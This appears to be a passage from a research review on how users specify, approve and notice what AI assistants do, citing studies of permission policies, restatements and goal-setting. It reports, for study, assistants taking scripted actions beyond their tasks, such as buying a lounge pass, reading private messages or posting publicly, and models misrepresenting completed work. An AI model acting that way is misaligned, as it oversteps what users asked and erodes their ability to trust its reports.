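Comparable records from other kinds of assistant are scarce. Programmers publish their projects with the logs included, but hardly anyone publishes their calendar and mail.

The closest large source of evidence is ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI took past conversations from users who allow it to use their data, regenerated the last reply with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had software label the results. Compared with GPT-5.5, the new model misrepresented its completed work about 30 percent less often and concealed uncertainty 10 percent less often. These results concern what an assistant tells the user and don't measure how often it misunderstood the request. The regenerated replies also had no real user who could object to them.

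Judging by the coding records, users of an assistant that moves meetings will probably leave out details they care about and object when it ignores a limit they have stated. How often they do either is much less likely to match the coding records, since a user who delegates a calendar may not look at it again until the meeting is due to start.

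## Studies of what users expect, approve and notice

Session logs rarely show what users thought of changes they didn't comment on. Researchers who recruit participants can learn more by asking them what they expect from an assistant, letting them approve or refuse its actions, and then showing them what it did. Most of these studies are small, and several rely on self-reports.

### Predictability and legibility

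Robotics researchers study how predictable a machine's behaviour is to someone who knows its goal, and how **legible** it is, meaning how quickly an observer can tell its goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa modelled both mathematically in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), and their experiments confirmed that the two can conflict.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates the conflict with a robot reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. A straight path is what an observer who knows the target expects, but at first it could lead to either object. If the arm swings wide at the start, the target becomes clear sooner, but the path looks odd to anyone who already knew it. For a series of separate steps, the measure of legibility is:

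Legibility = Σ f(t) · P(true goal | acts up to step t) / Σ f(t)

The weights f(t) are larger for early steps. Suppose an assistant is looking for an hour on Thursday that suits Dana, and the user, who is watching, suspects it might be clearing all of Tuesday afternoon. If the assistant starts with the user's own calendar, the user might give the true goal a probability of .50 after the first step, .60 after the second and 1 after the third. If it starts with Dana's working hours, the probabilities might be .90, .95 and 1. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, legibility is .62 in the first case and .93 in the second, although the assistant books the same hour in both.

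*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) scores a robot's predictability by the average log-probability per step of its actions, given its goal. A similar score would work for an assistant. If a user thinks a meeting has a 60 percent chance of being booked for 3:00 and a 5 percent chance of being booked for 8:30, the assistant scores −0.5 for booking 3:00 and −3.0 for booking 8:30.

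An assistant can make its purpose clear by writing "Looking for an hour when Dana is at work," without changing what it does, whereas a robot arm has to bend its path to reveal its target. But the user sees this message only after handing over the task, so it doesn't help them decide whether to send the request.

There is little direct evidence on how well users can predict what an assistant will do. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) observed ten professional designers working with an agent that built web pages on a shared canvas, one visible step at a time. All ten reported that they could anticipate its next steps, and five reported that they had noticed it misreading the task. The researchers did not compare these predictions with what the agent then did. The designers were also predicting from work already under way, which is probably easier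 than predicting from a request alone.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people who had never used an agent were much less confident. They generally didn't know what to expect from a prompt, and hesitated to send one in case it set off unnecessary or excessive work. Some typed only the first step of a task, planning to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote very detailed prompts to stop the agent going astray.

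Neither study estimates P(surprise), which in the earlier loss model is the probability that the user would not have predicted what the assistant did. Researchers could measure it by showing people a request, asking what the assistant will change and leave alone, and comparing their answers with a log of its actions.

### Writing for an AI and for a colleague

Experienced users write long prompts too. Petridis and colleagues studied 16 professionals, who wrote an average of 346 words when describing a project to an AI and 175 when describing it to a colleague. All 16 told the AI exactly what to produce. Eight listed the sources it should use, and seven set rules for when it had to stop and check in. One expected an AI to "steamroll right ahead". Another worried that an AI told to use a database would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that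 a simple one was enough.

Participants typically explained why the project mattered and what would count as success in both the colleague's version and the longer AI version. One participant's AI version contained the colleague's version in full, followed by instructions on daily reports. These users described the work at several levels of abstraction and used the lower ones to guard against surprises. An assistant that looked only at the detailed steps would miss part of what they had written.

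Detailed control also created a new problem. The participant who asked for daily reports added that the AI was otherwise free to explore as widely as it liked. No participant gave a colleague this kind of permission, because they took a colleague's freedom for granted. People who start listing an assistant's duties may also have to spell out what it is allowed to do.

Most participants wanted something different from what they wrote. They hoped for an AI that would question unclear aims at the start and push back on mistaken assumptions, without the social effort of managing a colleague. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an assistant could show a rough draft, run a small version of the whole project, and agree in advance on when to check in, but they have not tested these ideas. All the participants worked at the researchers' institution and had long experience with AI tools, so people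 with less experience may write quite differently.

### Approving each act or setting rules in advance

Users can also try to limit surprises by controlling what an assistant may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of doing this. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and travel planning. The script included 18 actions by the assistant, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach.

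- **Approval of every act.** 34 participants allowed or refused each of the 18 acts.
- **Automated review.** For 44 participants, a model let eight acts run and passed the other ten to the participant.
- **Standing rules.** 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless acts, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

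Standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants asked to approve each act blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, those with automated review 53.9 percent, and those with standing rules 39.6 percent. After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each act and 14.5 points less than automated review. The difference from automated review was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

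Yan assigned all of the last recruits to the standing rules, so the full comparison was not fully randomized. Among the participants assigned at random, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they made most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 acts of overreach that the assistant carried out in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The table shows how often participants approved each act when the assistant asked.

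| Act outside the day's tasks | Approval of every act | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
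| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never" or "allow", so it partly reflects who was still being asked. That can't explain the whole gap, because the assistant carried out 60 percent of the overreach across everyone with standing rules, compared with 40 percent when participants approved every act. Yan's data don't show why. People who had already set rules may have relaxed because they felt they had dealt with the risks.

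### What an approval shows

Participants do not seem to have clicked through the prompts blindly. Even with standing rules, they were about twice as likely to approve the call to the airport as the public post. They also didn't rush, as Yan's figures work out to about nine seconds per prompt for people with standing rules and eight for people who had to approve each act. The two groups saw different mixes of acts, however.

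Participants may not have wanted everything they approved. Before the task, they had said whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first or never do them. People with standing rules were later asked 56 times to approve acts they had said an assistant should never do, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they saw the particular case, or found it harder to refuse a specific, reasonable-sounding offer than to reject the general idea. No real money or messages were at stake, which would make either more likely.

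The prompts also didn't mark which acts were outside the day's tasks. Participants had to remember what they had asked for, and many may have judged an act by whether it would help with the trip, as confirming the flight clearly would. If people judge permission requests by whether the act serves their broader goal, prompts are a poor way to keep an assistant to the narrower task, because acts that go beyond the task often serve that goal well.

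These acts are arguably not overreach, because a user who agrees to a lounge pass has authorised it, even though the original request didn't include it. Yan uses "overreach" for anything outside the assigned tasks, but accepts that the approvals were consistent with the rules participants had set. The approvals are worrying only if people gave them without understanding or attention. At the end of the study, participants marked each completed act as "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Those answers would help settle the question, but Yan does not report them.

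Participants' sense of control is no guide either. They reported high control in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them.

### Why general rules were hard to set

A rule about spending money covers both the $35 ride to the airport that the user asked for and the lounge pass that nobody mentioned, so "never" would block both and "allow" would permit both. Participants seem to have anticipated this problem. They chose "ask" in 53 of the 66 cases where they had given different answers to two examples from the same category. The few "never" rules blocked 11 necessary acts.

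Participants also chose "ask" when a category was not mixed. In the private information category, 23 of the 35 chose it, although every act there was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing acceptable. They couldn't know this when they set the rule, so keeping the decision open was sensible.

The categories describe an act's consequences, so they can't determine whether it falls within the scope of the user's request. A rule such as "buy only what I asked for" would separate the ride from the lounge pass, but none of the three designs offered one. Software may be able to apply such a rule in simple cases. The model in the automated review compared each act with the user's tasks, and it referred all seven acts of overreach to the user but only three of the eleven necessary ones. If it had refused those ten acts instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach but also blocked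 three necessary acts. The refused acts would have included the airport call that almost everyone approved.

Yan suggests letting people narrow their rules as they go, for example by allowing messages to one recipient after several approvals. Yan also suggests giving people a few seconds to cancel actions that are easy to reverse. Standing rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but they did not reliably save time over the simulated day because people had to set them up.

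### Showing users how the system read them

An assistant can reduce misunderstandings by restating a request before or after acting on it. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, tested an early version of this idea in Microsoft Excel. The Codex model turned a user's request into code, and the system translated the code back into short, editable steps in English. These steps showed the user what the system had done and gave an example of wording that would reliably make it do the same again.

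In one task, participants had to count how often New Orleans had won the Super Bowl. Codex sometimes counted the games played in New Orleans instead. The answer alone would have been just a number, but the first step of the restatement showed that Codex had selected rows where the host city was New Orleans. One participant saw this immediately and pointed the system to the column of winners.

Twelve people used this system, and another twelve used one that offered general advice on how to phrase requests. All 24 finished every task. Those who saw restatements took about 33 minutes and the others about 28, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups gave similar ratings for effort and usability, but they differed in how they recovered from mistakes. People who saw restatements moved on to the next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group, because they could tell when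 an answer was partly right and build on it. The other group was more likely to discard useful partial answers in the two longer tasks.

Restating a request as individual operations also trains users to think in those operations. Participants began to copy the 2023 system's vocabulary, and one described learning "what it wants me to say". This made the system easier to control, but users had to translate their requests into its terms. Such a restatement would also be a poor way to check whether an assistant has understood the user's purpose. "Select Thursday, find a free hour, send invitation" could accurately describe what an assistant did with Dana's meeting without revealing that it had assumed the user wanted a free Tuesday afternoon.

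Later systems show users more before they act. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a planning mode for an Excel agent that asks questions, presents a plan and waits for the user to agree before editing anything. Molinaro and colleagues cite the paper to support the idea that reviewing proposed actions helps users specify what they need.

Yan's results are a reason to be cautious about plans, since people may approve a step because it sounds useful. A plan for Dana's meeting would be easier to judge if it separated the steps the user asked for from any the assistant added.

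### When the user has no settled goal

Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people often lack the definite goal that restating a request assumes. In their account, people typically begin a complex task with a vague idea and refine it by thinking, sketching and trying things out. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep, and wakes to a flood.

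Jo and colleagues describe three ways an assistant can disrupt this process. It may produce a finished essay before the user has worked out what to argue. It may satisfy the user at first but leave them worse off, like a student who gets the answers to a problem set and learns nothing. Or its first draft may anchor the user, who then fails to consider better alternatives.

Jo and colleagues propose training assistants to identify the kind of task, infer how far the user has got with it, and choose a response to suit. For example, the assistant might ask a writer who has only a topic what the main argument is, and write a draft for one who has a full outline. They have not built this system, but they tried two existing methods on realistic examples. CollabLLM often produced polished work too early, and STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help.

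Jo and colleagues call a goal abstract when the person hasn't worked it out, which is different from a high level of abstraction in action identification theory. "Free this afternoon to finish a report" is a high-level description, but it may be completely settled. Someone choosing between two fonts is thinking at a low level and may have no idea which they prefer. An assistant therefore needs to judge both the level of a request and how firmly the user has decided.

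The proposal also risks replacing one wrong guess with another. A student who asks for a solution may need help with the concepts, as Jo and colleagues suppose, or may already understand them and want to check an answer. If the assistant withholds the solution because it infers that the student is at an early stage of learning, it overrides an explicit request with its own view of what is good for the student. The assistant could avoid this by offering the student the choice, though that would mean asking another question.

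### Details that users didn't notice deciding

Even users with a clear aim may leave many of the details to the assistant. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split 638 real chatbot conversations into separate requirements and trace who had introduced or influenced each one. The conversations covered programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75 to 89 percent of the work of shaping goals. The chatbots rarely set the overall aim, but they contributed more as goals became more specific.

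In a separate test with simulated users, the assistant decided 70 percent of the requirements when users gave only general directions, up from 31 percent. The effect may be smaller, because the reported increases for the two kinds of interface tested were 32 and 18 percentage points, both below the overall increase of 39. More involvement by the assistant didn't improve the results, since the number of requirements in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the work.

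When assistants had to message the user about their next action before using a tool, they contributed directly to 43 percent of the requirements, compared with 25 percent when they could act without a message. The messages gave them a chance to suggest next steps, so an explanation meant to make an assistant more predictable may also give it more influence over what the user asks for.

Users may not notice this influence. Kim and colleagues asked ten people to plan a trip with a chatbot, then showed them an analysis of who had contributed what. Nine said they noticed things they had missed. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Participants lowered their ratings of their own part in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. The scores on the screen may have influenced them, and ten frequent users planning trips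 are a narrow sample.

Users wouldn't necessarily object to the decisions they fail to notice. Someone who asks an assistant to plan a day in New York may be glad not to choose the time of every rest stop. Unnoticed decisions become a problem when the assistant settles a detail that matters to the user and doesn't point it out. In the simulations, about 35 percent of the requirements that assistants introduced were completed in the same turn, so the user could object only after the work was done.

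### Goals written by an AI

People are less ready to treat a larger goal as their own when an AI has written it. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), Chi, Rietsche and colleagues asked 470 American adults to write about their past year. Half then wrote three personal goals. The other half retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had drawn from their reflections.

The AI's goals were more specific and measurable than the goals people wrote themselves, and scored higher for quality (4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.70). But people felt less ownership of the AI's goals, rating them 4.19 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.22 for their own. Among the 332 participants who returned two weeks later, 72.8 percent of those who had written their own goals reported acting on at least two, compared with 46.6 percent of those with AI-written goals. The loss of ownership was greatest among people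 with little confidence in their own abilities, who may be the most likely to ask for help.

This seems to conflict with the early experiments on emergence, in which people who were thinking about details were more open to a suggested meaning. But the conditions were very different. Chi and colleagues' participants had just reflected on the most significant moments of their year, so they probably had their own purposes in mind, and action identification theory predicts that such people will resist new ones. They also knew where the suggested goals came from. The coffee drinkers in the earlier experiment read the suggestion in the wording of a questionnaire and may not have recognised it as a suggestion.

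Chi and colleagues' participants also could not edit or reject the goals. The result applies to finished goals supplied by an AI, and may not apply to suggestions that the user can revise. In Son and colleagues' second study, 12 designers used an agent that adapted to their edits as it worked. While watching it, they discovered preferences they had not considered and expressed them by changing the design themselves.

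Ownership also matters less when the assistant does the work. A person's goal to exercise achieves nothing unless they exercise, but an assistant can move Dana's meeting whether or not the user feels attached to the reason for moving it. The greater danger is that a busy user accepts a purpose the assistant suggested, and the assistant acts on it. None of these studies tested this, but researchers could have an assistant suggest a purpose to people who are either absorbed in the details of a task or thinking about why they are doing it, then ask them a day later whether the purpose was really theirs.
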